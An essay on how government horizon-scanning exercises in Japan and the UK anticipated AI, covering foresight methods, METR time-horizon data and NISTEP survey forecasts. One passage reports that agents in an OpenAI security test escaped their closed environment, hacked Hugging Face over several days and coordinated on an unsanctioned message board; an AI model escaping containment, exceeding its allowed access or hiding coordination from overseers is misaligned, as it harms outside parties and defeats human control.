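# What government horizon scanning got right and wrong about artificial intelligence

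## What government horizon scanning is and how its record on AI can be judged

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter to policy. Governments commission it so that ministers and officials learn of a new technology, a disease or a social change while there is still time to prepare. Japan has run national technology surveys since 1971, and the United Kingdom, the United States, Singapore, the European Union, Finland and Canada have also built programmes. Many of these programmes covered artificial intelligence (AI). The turning points in AI's history have known dates, so readers can compare the programmes' reports with what happened.

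### The methods and who pays for them

Horizon scanning is one part of foresight, the practice of thinking methodically about possible futures. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) sets out the cycle that a European Commission expert group took as its standard: collect intelligence, make sense of it, choose priorities, and implement them. Scanning is mostly part of the first step. Cuhls argues that if the work stops there, the findings stay too vague to act on. An example of foresight in the fuller sense is BOHEMIA, a European Commission project that contributed to the planning of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

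Scanners may search for anything new, or they may monitor a known issue for evidence that it is growing or fading. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, has used software to search open sources for signs of disease outbreaks, with experts sifting the results. Scanners hope to find weak signals, which are early, often small or local, signs of a change that may become important. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, give the example of a tweet about a Tasmanian devil with a tumour on its face, which could be the first sign of a new threat to the species.

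In a Delphi survey, many experts answer a questionnaire in two or more rounds, seeing the earlier results before they answer again. For example, the organisers might ask several hundred engineers when driverless taxis will be common in large cities, show them the spread of answers, and ask again. Conservation scientists have adapted this method for horizon scanning, in a procedure that Wintle and colleagues describe. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues anonymously. The group scores all the issues, also anonymously, and the facilitator keeps a shortlist about twice as long as the final list will be. Each participant then investigates about five issues that someone else proposed, usually outside their own specialty, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions. After a workshop, everyone scores the issues again, and the group publishes the top 15 each year.

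A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Planners use scenarios to test their plans and usually don't assign them probabilities. They often build scenarios from critical uncertainties, which are factors that are important to the outcome and hard to predict. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK Government Office for Science, illustrates this with two axes: whether the UK leads or follows in innovation, and whether nations are open or closed to one another. Combining them gives four possible worlds, and officials can ask how a policy would fare in each.

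Most of the clients are public bodies. The Government Office for Science advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet and trains civil servants in these methods. Singapore has a Centre for Strategic Futures, and Germany's environment agency and the European Commission both took up scanning at about the same time. The US Forest Service began a scan on "natural resources and the environment", found this too broad, and narrowed it to forests. The Government Office for Science lists the aims of scanning as earlier warning of change, policies that hold up under different conditions, agreement among the people affected, and better investment decisions. Researchers also run scans that nobody in government asked for, which Wintle and colleagues think may be less likely to be followed up. They also cite a point from the futures researcher Wendy Schultz that applies to every scan: officials are supposed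 to base policy on evidence, while scanners look for issues on which the evidence is still thin.

### What happened in AI

AI became a research field in 1956. For decades many of its leading researchers tried to write the rules of reasoning by hand. The commercial form of this approach was the expert system, a program containing many if-then rules that engineers had drawn from human specialists, such as doctors who diagnosed infections. By the late 1980s AI was a billion-dollar industry, but expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. Investors lost interest in the 1990s, in one of the slumps that people in the field call AI winters.

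Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, was the approach that succeeded. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a deep neural network, a program made of many layers of simple units whose connections the computer tunes on data. Deep learning, the use of such networks, then spread through the field. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that relates each word in a passage to the others and that developers can train efficiently on enormous amounts of text.

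OpenAI used the transformer for its GPT models. It released GPT-3 in 2020. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could also translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. GPT-3 was an early general-purpose AI model, which is a model that is trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. Governments later began using the term "frontier AI" for the most capable of these models at a given time. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 it had more than 100 million users. In 2025 and 2026 developers increasingly ran general-purpose models as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, run code, use the internet and correct their own mistakes with little supervision.

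How fast did the models improve? The most widely cited yardstick comes from METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. To obtain it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one second to 30 hours of human work. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to the results:

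p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The number β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so p is one half.

The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run by itself, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human in the comparison is someone new to the job, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an employee who knows the code. Later figures come from that page and from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), in which METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reviews one of her own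 forecasts.

| Model (developer) | Released | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

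From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled every 207 days (about seven months), and Kwa and colleagues already suspected that the pace had increased in 2024. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same rate.

The estimated growth rate is much more certain than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.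 By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were also becoming inadequate for measuring the longest horizons. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task set.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that growth remained exponential for some abilities, but that models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations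 useful.

Other testers found a similar gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections in the style of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes what others have extrapolated from the chart, so the comparison does not undermine METR's own measurements, but it is a strong reason not to read a time horizon in hours as a claim about jobs. For judging old forecasts, the time horizon is most useful as evidence of how quickly AI has improved.

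One event in 2026 is evidence about AI's consequences rather than its capability. In July, during an OpenAI security test, agents escaped the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed this itself. The first press reports, including *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), described a single agent, but more than one took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices, describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board.

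### Five tests

Against this record, five questions can be put to any exercise.

1. Did its authors list AI at all? In a catalogue of a hundred technologies a mention earns little credit, but an omission is telling.
2. Did they name the technical route? The systems of 2026 came from general models that learn from large amounts of data. Someone who expected intelligent machines to come out of hand-written rules, or out of a separate program for each task, had the destination without the road.
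3. Was the timing right? Where the authors gave a year, it can stand against the dates above. Where they gave only a period, such as "by 2030", the question is whether the development arrived inside it or long before.
4. Were the consequences right? These include who uses AI, whose work it changes, and what goes wrong, up to and including agents that break into another company's computers.
5. Did a decision change? The evidence would be a law, a budget, a new institution or a revised plan that somebody can trace to the exercise.

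The answers need to stay separate, because an exercise can do well on one test and badly on the next, and an average would hide the difference. A panel that foresaw capable AI in the 2020s but expected it to take over manual work first, and writing and programming last, would be right about the timing but wrong about the consequences.

### Why scoring is hard

Most people who do this work deny that they are predicting anything. Cuhls writes that foresight "is not prediction", and the Government Office for Science illustrates its guide with a cone that widens from the present to many possible futures. This is a fair defence against being marked wrong on a single scenario, but a weaker one for scans, because they are meant to detect important developments early and one can check whether they did.

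Vague wording is a bigger obstacle. "AI will transform the economy" fits almost any outcome. A resolvable forecast has a date and a criterion precise enough for someone to mark it right or wrong, and few government documents contain one. Cotra made such a forecast in January 2026, predicting that by the end of the year the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. Even a forecast this clear was hard to score, because 24 hours is beyond the point at which METR stopped trusting the task set Cotra had in mind.

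Hindsight also makes it easy to notice only the successes. A group that lists 15 emerging issues a year will have listed 150 after a decade, and a few will look prophetic whatever the group's skill. A fair assessment checks the whole list and counts what it left out as well as what it got wrong. Some organisers report a realisation rate, which is the share of forecast developments later judged to have happened fully or in part. A generous reading of "in part" can raise that rate a great deal.

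Some of the work is also secret. The Government Office for Science keeps part of its trend analysis and its "What if …?" cards for civil servants, and intelligence agencies hold back far more. An outsider who scores the published reports cannot tell whether ministers were reading something better. Secrecy affects the fifth test most, because any influence a report has on a decision usually comes through meetings and internal papers. An official who acted on a warning may also have heard it from other people.

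Scenarios need a different treatment, because their writers give no probabilities and do not expect any one scenario to come true. Their range can still be tested, because a set of scenarios implies that the future worth planning for lies somewhere among them. If events fall outside all of them, the set has failed. Suppose a ministry had drawn up four scenarios for 2030, and in the boldest, AI could handle programming tasks of up to an hour. OpenAI's o3 passed that mark in April 2025, five years early, so any plan the ministry had tested only against those scenarios would not have been tested against AI's actual progress.

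A set of scenarios that ranges from stagnation to machines that outthink humanity can hardly be wrong, but it gives a minister very little information. A set can also include every element of what happened without combining them in any one scenario. For instance, very capable agents and weak control over what they do may appear only in separate scenarios. Judging a set therefore requires checking both how much it ruled out and whether any single scenario resembles what happened.

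## Japan's expert surveys, 1971 to 2025

Japan's government has asked experts to forecast science and technology about every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, took over the work with the fifth survey, in 1992, and published the results of the twelfth in May 2025. According to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011), no other country has an unbroken series of this kind. Every edition has included a Delphi survey, and the forecasts now number about 10,000. They show when Japanese experts took AI seriously, when they lost interest in it and how far off their predicted dates were.

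### How the survey works

Panels of specialists write the topics, each a short description of something that might exist within about 30 years. For the 2019 survey, they drew on older topics and on 233 signals from horizon scanning, according to NISTEP's *Reference Materials on the Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2019). An 11-member committee and 74 panel members settled on 702 topics in seven fields, from health to space. NISTEP then asked experts about the topics in a web questionnaire. NISTEP's *Preliminary Delphi Results of the 11th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2019) reports that 6,697 people answered in February and March 2019. NISTEP showed them the results and asked the same questions again in May and June, when 5,352 answered.

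Respondents rate how important each topic is to Japan and how competitive Japan is in it, and NISTEP converts both answers to a scale from −2 to +2. Respondents also tick the five-year periods in which they expect "technical realisation" and "social realisation". Technical realisation means that the technology performs as intended somewhere in the world, even if only in a laboratory where its further development is in sight. Social realisation means that people in Japan can use it as a product or service. NISTEP publishes the median year for each, so half of the respondents expected the development by that year and half expected it later or not at all.

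The survey has always been large. The first had 644 topics and 2,482 responses, and the fifth had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses. The most recent had 836 topics, according to NISTEP's *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024), and more than 4,700 experts took part.

Between 2015 and 2019, the share of respondents from universities rose from 49% to 67%, while the share from companies and other employers outside research institutes fell from 36% to 15%. In the field that covers computing, the latter share was 22%. The survey therefore drew less on companies at a time when company laboratories such as Google's and OpenAI's were making the fastest progress, developing the language models that would soon overtake the forecasts.

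### How often the topics mention AI

Two NISTEP researchers searched all twelve surveys for "AI" and the Japanese term for artificial intelligence. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *Trends in Forecasts about Generative AI and Artificial Intelligence*, found 122 topics. None came from the surveys of 1971, 1977 or 1982. The later surveys divide as follows:

| 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
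|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

The surveys differ in size, but the share of topics mentioning AI follows the same pattern. It fell from 1.2% in 1987 to zero of 832 topics in 2010, then rose to 4.1% in 2019 and 5.3% in 2025.

Kishimoto and Tomizawa link the two peaks to booms in AI research. The panels choose topics a few years before publication, so the 1987 list dates from the early 1980s, when expert systems were attracting money. Between the booms, investors abandoned AI and the panels dropped it too. The count reached zero two years before a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest, then rose after 2010 with the boom in deep learning.

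The keyword search behind this result finds only topics that contain the keyword. In the 2019 survey, the panels wrote 11 topics under the heading "Data science and AI", and only one, on standard development tools for AI software, has "AI" in its wording. The search misses the other ten, which include speech recognition, natural conversation, the theory of deep learning and the automatic generation of text and images. It also misses a topic elsewhere in the survey on translating film dialogue in real time.

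Surveys with low counts also included topics on tasks that people now associate with AI. Yokoo mentions a topic in the 2010 survey on using expressways more efficiently through automated driving, which depends on machines that recognise what is around them. In 1977, ten years before the first topic that mentions AI, a panel proposed programming computers by voice. The zero in 2010 therefore doesn't mean that Japan's experts expected no progress on such tasks.

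The surveys had stopped treating machine intelligence as a field with its own future. An official who read the 2010 survey could have learned that cars might drive themselves, but would have found no topic naming AI to suggest that one technology might soon change driving, medicine, translation and office work together. The only topic naming AI in the 2005 survey was an "artificial intelligence chip" that would understand emotions, and respondents gave it a low importance score.

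The wording of the topics also shows that the panels had in mind technical approaches that did not lead to the AI systems of 2026. A 1987 topic described a teaching program with the knowledge of a veteran teacher, that is, an expert system. Four surveys in a row, from 1987 to 2001, included a hybrid AI made by joining computer chips to living cells.

By 2015 the panels had moved on to practical jobs. Their six topics were an AI that helps family doctors with a first diagnosis, one that follows a conversation and joins in, one that teaches foreign languages, one that proposes settlements in disputes, one that referees sports, and a portable AI the size of a lunch box. The panels chose sensible tasks but imagined a separate machine for most of them, whereas people now use a single general-purpose model for the first four.

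In 2019 the panels knew that AI would progress by learning from data. They asked about machine learning on large, noisy datasets and about why deep learning works so well. AI that is both general and better than experts first appeared among the 122 topics in 2025, more than two years after the release of ChatGPT.

### The forecast dates and what happened

Some ideas stayed on the lists for decades. In 1987 a panel proposed a workstation that would stand in for a secretary, and another panel repeated the idea in 1992. It came back in 2019 as an AI that manages budgets, finds times and places for large meetings, prepares documents and drafts reports. The experts expected it to be in use in Japan 11 years later.

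The table compares this and four other topics from the 2019 survey with events up to December 2026. The first year in each forecast is for technical realisation and the second for social realisation.

| Topic in the 2019 survey | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation that feels natural to a human | 2028 / 2030 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Text, images and sound generated to a standard that seems natural | 2027 / 2029 | Text and images in public use by 2022, sound by 2024 |
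| Programs written, debugged and tested automatically | 2029 / 2032 | Coding agents in wide use by 2025 |
| An AI that does secretarial work | 2027 / 2030 | Most of the tasks possible by 2026, with uneven reliability |
| Automatic drafting and amendment of legislation | 2028 / 2033 | Models draft legal text on request; a complete system is still to come |

The forecast for conversation was the clearest miss. Kishimoto and Tomizawa describe ChatGPT as natural enough to make users feel they are talking to a person, which nearly matches the 2019 topic. ChatGPT arrived more than five years before the forecast date for technical realisation and more than seven years before the date for social realisation. The experts had little excuse, because OpenAI had announced GPT-2, which could already write passable paragraphs, six days before the first round of the questionnaire opened.

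Automatic programming is harder to assess because the topic combines several things. It describes software that writes, corrects, verifies and tests programs, a resulting leap in productivity, and a single place from which anyone can download the world's open-source modules. Coding agents had done much of the first part by 2025, four years ahead of the technical date, but the download service is a separate matter. Kishimoto and Tomizawa, who sorted the topics by subject, labelled this one by its download service and put it in a group on disinformation, so a reader of their list could easily overlook the survey's best description of AI coding.

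Earlier surveys had included similar topics. The 1977 survey forecast programming by voice in 1996, and the 1992 survey forecast that better verification would allow fast development of large, error-free software in 2009. NISTEP's panels reviewed both topics in 2009 and marked them as unrealised, voice programming because there was little need for it and error-free software because it was too difficult. By 2026 people were using ordinary language, spoken or typed, to describe programs for an agent to write. The need had existed, but the technology of the 1990s could not meet it.

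The secretarial forecast was closer. Models in 2026 can draft reports, prepare papers and arrange meetings. But in the trial on real tasks at Epoch AI, no model met the institute's standard for its own staff, and few offices would let a model spend a budget unsupervised. The 2027 date for the technology looks only slightly late, and the 2030 date for everyday use may turn out to be about right.

For legislation, 77% of respondents thought the law would have to change before Japan could use such a system, one of the highest figures for any computing topic. They also expected a five-year gap between technical and social realisation, compared with two years for conversation. This was good judgement, because a legislature has its own reasons for being slow to adopt language models, even though the models could write legal prose much sooner than the experts expected.

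Most of the dates in the 2019 survey lie in 2027 or later. If a technology has already arrived ahead of its date, the forecast was too pessimistic, but forecasts that were too optimistic can't be proven wrong until their dates pass. The experts may prove to have been too optimistic about other technologies. For example, they expected consumers to make 30% of their everyday payments in cryptocurrency by 2033.

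The dates also bunch together. For 84 of the 107 computing topics, the median date for technical realisation fell between 2026 and 2030. Respondents expected both natural conversation and the end of printed books in 2028. Dates this close together are of little help to a ministry that has to decide what to prepare for first.

The importance scores were no better as a guide. Respondents ranked the topic on generating text, images and sound ninth out of 11 in its group, and the topic on extracting information from documents and conversations first. Today's language models both extract information and write text.

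The 2019 experts expected AI's consequences to come slowly. They forecast that by 2036 AI would automate most work and about 30% of working-age people would have no job. They expected a social agreement on how people and machines should live together, including a new set of "three laws" for machines, by 2035. It is too early to judge these forecasts. The experts rated defence against computer intrusion second in importance among all the computing topics, and one topic was defensive AI that detects malicious software and improves itself. In Kishimoto and Tomizawa's summary, none of the 122 topics describes AI agents breaking into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

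### What "partly realised" hides

NISTEP assesses its own old forecasts. For the 2010 survey, it asked its 12 panels to classify each topic from the first five surveys as fully, partly or not realised. The panels judged about 70% to be at least partly realised, which Yokoo takes as evidence that the surveys are reliable to a certain extent.

Much of that result comes from the middle category, topics judged partly realised. The panels used it when some of what a topic described had come about, and also when a topic was true on one reading and false on another. According to NISTEP, 28% of the first survey's topics were fully realised after 20 years, but only 10% of the fifth survey's. If the combined share of fully and partly realised topics stayed anywhere near 70%, most of the fifth survey's successes were partial.

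The fall may reflect harder topics rather than worse forecasting. The early surveys contained many practical and social goals, such as a national network for emergency medical care, and later panels added more basic science. The panels also blamed technical difficulty for a growing share of the failures, which is consistent with this explanation. Even so, anyone who quotes the 70% should also quote the share of full successes.

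The panels marked some forecasts generously. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that the panels thought had come true more than five years early, though all 13 were only partly realised. One was a forecast that humanity would balance the Earth's heat budget by 2016, through natural energy and less waste heat. The panels counted this as partly realised at the end of 2009, when greenhouse gases were still accumulating in the atmosphere.

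Another of the 13 was about AI. In 1992, experts had forecast AI that imitates the brain's thought process for 2017, and the panels judged this partly realised by the end of 2009. At that time, deep learning had not yet had its breakthrough, and the best-known AI programs played chess or filtered email. The panels found AI ahead of schedule, but no topic in their own survey mentioned it.

The realisation rate also leaves out timing. NISTEP did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to say which year something happened. A technology expected in 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counts as much as one that arrived on time. However, Yokoo reports that 20% to 30% of the topics forecast for after the review had already been at least partly realised, so the experts were sometimes too cautious long before ChatGPT.

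There is also nothing to compare the 70% with. Nobody asked engineering students or science journalists to write their own list in 1971, and a list of fairly safe ideas would score well whoever wrote it. The rate leaves out technologies that no panel thought of, and Yokoo acknowledges that the surveys may have missed important ones.

NISTEP has continued to check its forecasts, which is unusual and to its credit. In August 2023 it published Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, another review of survey topics 20 years after the surveys. The marks for AI topics would be more useful if each topic contained a single claim and the reviewers recorded the year it came true.

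### What the second round does to the dates

The second round is the defining feature of a Delphi survey, and NISTEP has measured its effect. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *Analysis of "Future Perspectives by Field"* (2016) that the second round of the 2015 survey changed the median date for about a fifth of the topics, typically making it two or three years later. It also narrowed the spread of answers for about half of the topics. Respondents who saw that their answers differed from the majority's tended to move towards the majority.

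For AI, moving forecasts later made them less accurate. An expert who expected AI to converse fluently by 2023 would have seen in the first-round results that most colleagues disagreed, and might well have adopted a later date. The median can also shift because people drop out between rounds, as a fifth of them did in 2019.

But the effect is too small to explain the 2019 error. Yokoo and Koshiba studied topics from every field. Even a full three-year delay would account for less than half of the gap between ChatGPT's release and the forecast date for everyday use of conversational AI, so most of the error must have been present in the first round.

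Using a median probably did more harm, because it discards the views of a far-sighted minority. Yokoo illustrates this with cloning. The first survey, in 1971, gave 2000 as the date for cloning laboratory animals from ordinary body cells. In the 1997 survey, experts gave 2015 for livestock. They had answered just before scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. *Did the Technologies in Past Foresight Surveys Come True?* (2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, interprets the date of 2000 as meaning only that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run.

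Forecasts about cancer, by contrast, were too early. The 1977 survey gave 1993 as the date for preventing the spread of tumours in the body, and each later survey moved the date back, until the 2010 survey put general clinical use in 2032. The forecast date was always about 15 to 20 years away. Because the forecasts were seven years too late for conversation and decades too early for cancer treatment, no simple correction, such as subtracting five years from every date, would make them accurate.

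### The 2025 survey and its use by government

NISTEP prepared its latest survey between 2022 and 2024, so the panels had seen ChatGPT. NISTEP also had better early information than before, because from 2020 to 2023 it had asked its network of experts three times which technologies they were watching and received more than 2,300 answers. Kurogi (2025), in *The 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey*, plotted these on a map of research fields built from 73,276 publicly funded projects. Many of the answers concerned AI, and the map showed that they came from well beyond computer science, which a keyword count of the topics alone would have missed.

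In the Delphi part, 44 topics mention AI. On the 100-point scale that Kishimoto and Tomizawa use, the experts gave 86 to using AI to create jobs and halve working hours, and 85 to stopping the spread of disinformation. General AI that surpasses experts got 79, and preparing for a "singularity", when AI exceeds human ability, got 78. AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment got 72. That last score looks low in 2026, because METR has found that models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly.

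Koiwai (2026), in *Coexistence Across Boundaries*, lists the five topics with the highest scores in the whole survey: recycling materials in battery production, managing urban floods, predicting breaches in river embankments, keeping intruders out of critical computer systems, and forecasting severe weather. None mentions AI, though machine learning already contributes to some of them. They are reasonable priorities for a country with few raw materials and frequent floods. They also suggest that respondents judge importance by the problems they want solved, which puts a technology with many uses at a disadvantage.

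Recent events also affect the scores. Experts gave a portable sensor for infectious disease 1.00 in 2019 and 1.44 in a follow-up survey in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials can use such scores to learn what experts are worried about now, but not as early warning.

Unlike many foresight exercises, the survey has a designated readership. NISTEP designs it to inform Japan's Basic Plan, the government's five-year programme for science and technology, and hopes that funding agencies and companies will use it too. Kurogi describes the results as basic material for discussion. The survey gives experts a way to reach decision makers, but that is not evidence that a forecast about AI ever changed a plan. If ministers had accepted the 2019 dates, they would have thought they had until about 2030 to prepare for machines that converse and until 2032 for machines that program.

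The ratings of Japan's competitiveness would have been more useful than the forecast dates. Respondents rated extracting information from ordinary language the most important topic in its group, at 1.28, but they rated Japan's position in it at only 0.03, compared with 0.82 in advanced optical communications. More than three-quarters of them said the country needed to train and keep more specialists to achieve this, which a ministry could have acted on in 2019 without believing any of the dates.

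## The United Kingdom's scans and technology reviews, 2002 to 2017

The British government mostly asked for ideas, whereas Japan had asked experts for dates, so the British exercises are harder to score but contain more argument. Between 2002 and 2017, one small office ran a project on brains and computers, a scan of the next 50 years and a series of reviews of technologies that might bring economic growth. It was called the Office of Science and Technology until 2006, then the Office of Science and Innovation, and has been the Government Office for Science since 2007. Its futures programme is called Foresight.

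### Brains and computers, 2002 to 2004

In April 2002, Foresight began a project on cognitive systems, meaning brains or machines that process information in order to perceive, learn, reason, decide or act. Brain scientists and computer scientists had mostly worked apart for a decade or more, and Foresight wanted to know whether they could now help each other. The Office of Science and Technology's November 2003 summary, *Foresight Cognitive Systems Project*, attributes the separation partly to earlier disappointments in AI, which researchers had based on oversimplified ideas of how the brain works.

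Richard Morris, a neuroscientist at Edinburgh, and Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, coordinated the science. Foresight commissioned 11 reviews of current research, then asked groups from both fields to propose "grand challenges", one of which was to model speech and language on how the brain works. A year after the project ended, Foresight (2004) reported 352 participants in seven workshops and two conferences, and a cost of £355,000 against a budget of £250,000.

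The project came close to identifying the technical route that later succeeded. One review covered memory, reasoning and learning in machines, and the summary suggested that a better understanding of learning in the brain could lead to "brain-style" computing in everyday devices. Deep neural networks do take their basic idea from the brain. But the summary also warned that engineers would not get from speech recognition to natural dialogue "simply by throwing computer power at the problem". The warning was literally true, because OpenAI's GPT models also needed the transformer and a great deal of text, but it was misleading as advice. The transformer drew little on new discoveries about the brain, and much of the later progress in conversation came from training larger networks on more text with more computing power.

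Bill Sharpe, who worked for a Bristol technology company, wrote the project's report on uses and social effects. Sharpe, in *Foresight Cognitive Systems Project Applications and Impact*, started from a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between nerve cells, and each carries out about 10 operations a second:

10¹⁵ × 10 = 10¹⁶ operations per second

If computers kept improving at their usual rate, a £1,000 PC would reach this figure in 2030. Sharpe reported that researchers generally agreed it was simplistic to conclude that computers would then match people, because nobody knew how to organise so much power. But Sharpe saw that once the power was available, people could work out how to organise it, knowing that their machines were fast enough. New systems might then appear in a "Cambrian explosion", like the burst of new animal forms about 500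 million years ago. This is a fair description of the years after 2012, when researchers ran decades-old ideas about neural networks on fast graphics chips.

Sharpe also listed tasks that were hard for computers: speech, understanding language, understanding a scene, picking things up and planning a path across a room. The list gave officials in 2003 no reason to expect fluent conversation before housework. By 2026 general-purpose models were good at the first three tasks, but robots still had trouble handling unfamiliar objects in ordinary homes.

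The report was better on consequences. Sharpe expected software agents, meaning programs that act on their own and respond to one another, to trade goods and run networks. He predicted that it would be hard to determine who was responsible when several agents had contributed to a result, and that "unwelcome surprises" would follow as large numbers of them interacted in ways that nobody had designed. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was roughly this kind of surprise, although Sharpe was thinking mainly of simple programs that behave like ants in a colony, and each of OpenAI's agents was a capable programmer. Sharpe also considered whether a few companies would dominate the field, but he saw no particular reason to expect it and no reason to rule it out, so there is no prediction to judge.

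A funding decision followed, which is rare for work of this kind. The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, offered money if others would match it. The Trust and four public research councils invited proposals that combined the two fields, and had received 15 by December 2004. Foresight also paid for independent research, which found three new networks of scientists, though only 30 of the 110 people approached replied.

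It is much harder to connect the project with the AI that followed. The breakthrough of 2012 came from Toronto. The closest British match to what Foresight had hoped for was DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis had a doctorate in neuroscience and looked to the brain for ideas about machine learning. Foresight had guessed well about where useful ideas might come from, but that doesn't show the project led to DeepMind.

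### The Sigma and Delta scans of 2006

In December 2006 Foresight's Horizon Scanning Centre published two collections of short papers looking up to 50 years ahead. The Delta Scan had 100 papers on science and technology, and the Sigma Scan had 146 on all of public policy, according to Science|Business' *UK government scans the science and technology horizons* (2007). Cookson's Financial Times article *Vision of life in the middle of the century* (2006) gave a higher total of 270.

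The Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, compiled the Delta Scan. According to its *Science + Technology Outlook*, the institute reviewed existing forecasts, held ten workshops in the United States and Britain, interviewed a few dozen experts and put the results in a wiki-like online database. The Sigma Scan was a scan of other people's scans. Outsights, a management consultancy, and Ipsos MORI, a polling company, drew on think tanks, academic journals, newspapers, charities, blogs and professional futurists. *Foresight and Horizon Scanning* (2006) gives the full list. This method is an easy way to collect ideas, but it also picks up whatever futurists are already discussing, which in 2006 was robots.

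AI was a small part of both collections. King (2006), a presentation by the government's chief scientific adviser, David King, shows the themes emerging from the work that May, including "intentional biology", "mathematical world" and "extended self". None is named after AI. But one of the individual papers, a Sigma paper on information overload, was excellent. *UK foresight studies identify emerging trends over the next 50 years*, a selection from the scans by the design company Experientia, summarises it. The summary describes AI agents that "learn and understand natural languages in real time", sift large amounts of information and report what matters to their users, which may raise productivity. Many office workers in 2026 would recognise the assistant they use in this description. The summary gives no year and does not explain how a machine would come to understand language.

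A Delta paper forecast that computers that anticipate their users' needs and act without waiting for instructions might begin to have an impact within ten years, by 2016. This was partly right, because phones could by then remind their owners when to leave for the airport. But software that carries out whole tasks for its users did not spread until the agents of 2025 and 2026.

King told the Financial Times that government had to identify risks and opportunities at least five to ten years ahead. Cookson reports that the scans had already helped the Treasury with a report on long-term challenges and the Health and Safety Executive with its planning. According to The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate*, the Executive also used them to support a funding request. Neither account connects these uses with AI.

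### The paper on robot rights

The paper that attracted attention was *Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?*, part of the Sigma Scan and just over 700 words long. It argues that if engineers achieve AI and people use it widely, or if robots learn to reproduce or improve themselves, there may be calls to extend human rights to robots. Rights come with duties, so robots might also vote, pay taxes and do military service. A state that granted them full rights would owe them income support, housing and "robo-healthcare", and robots could sue if it refused. The paper also predicts benefits, including more output from robot labour.

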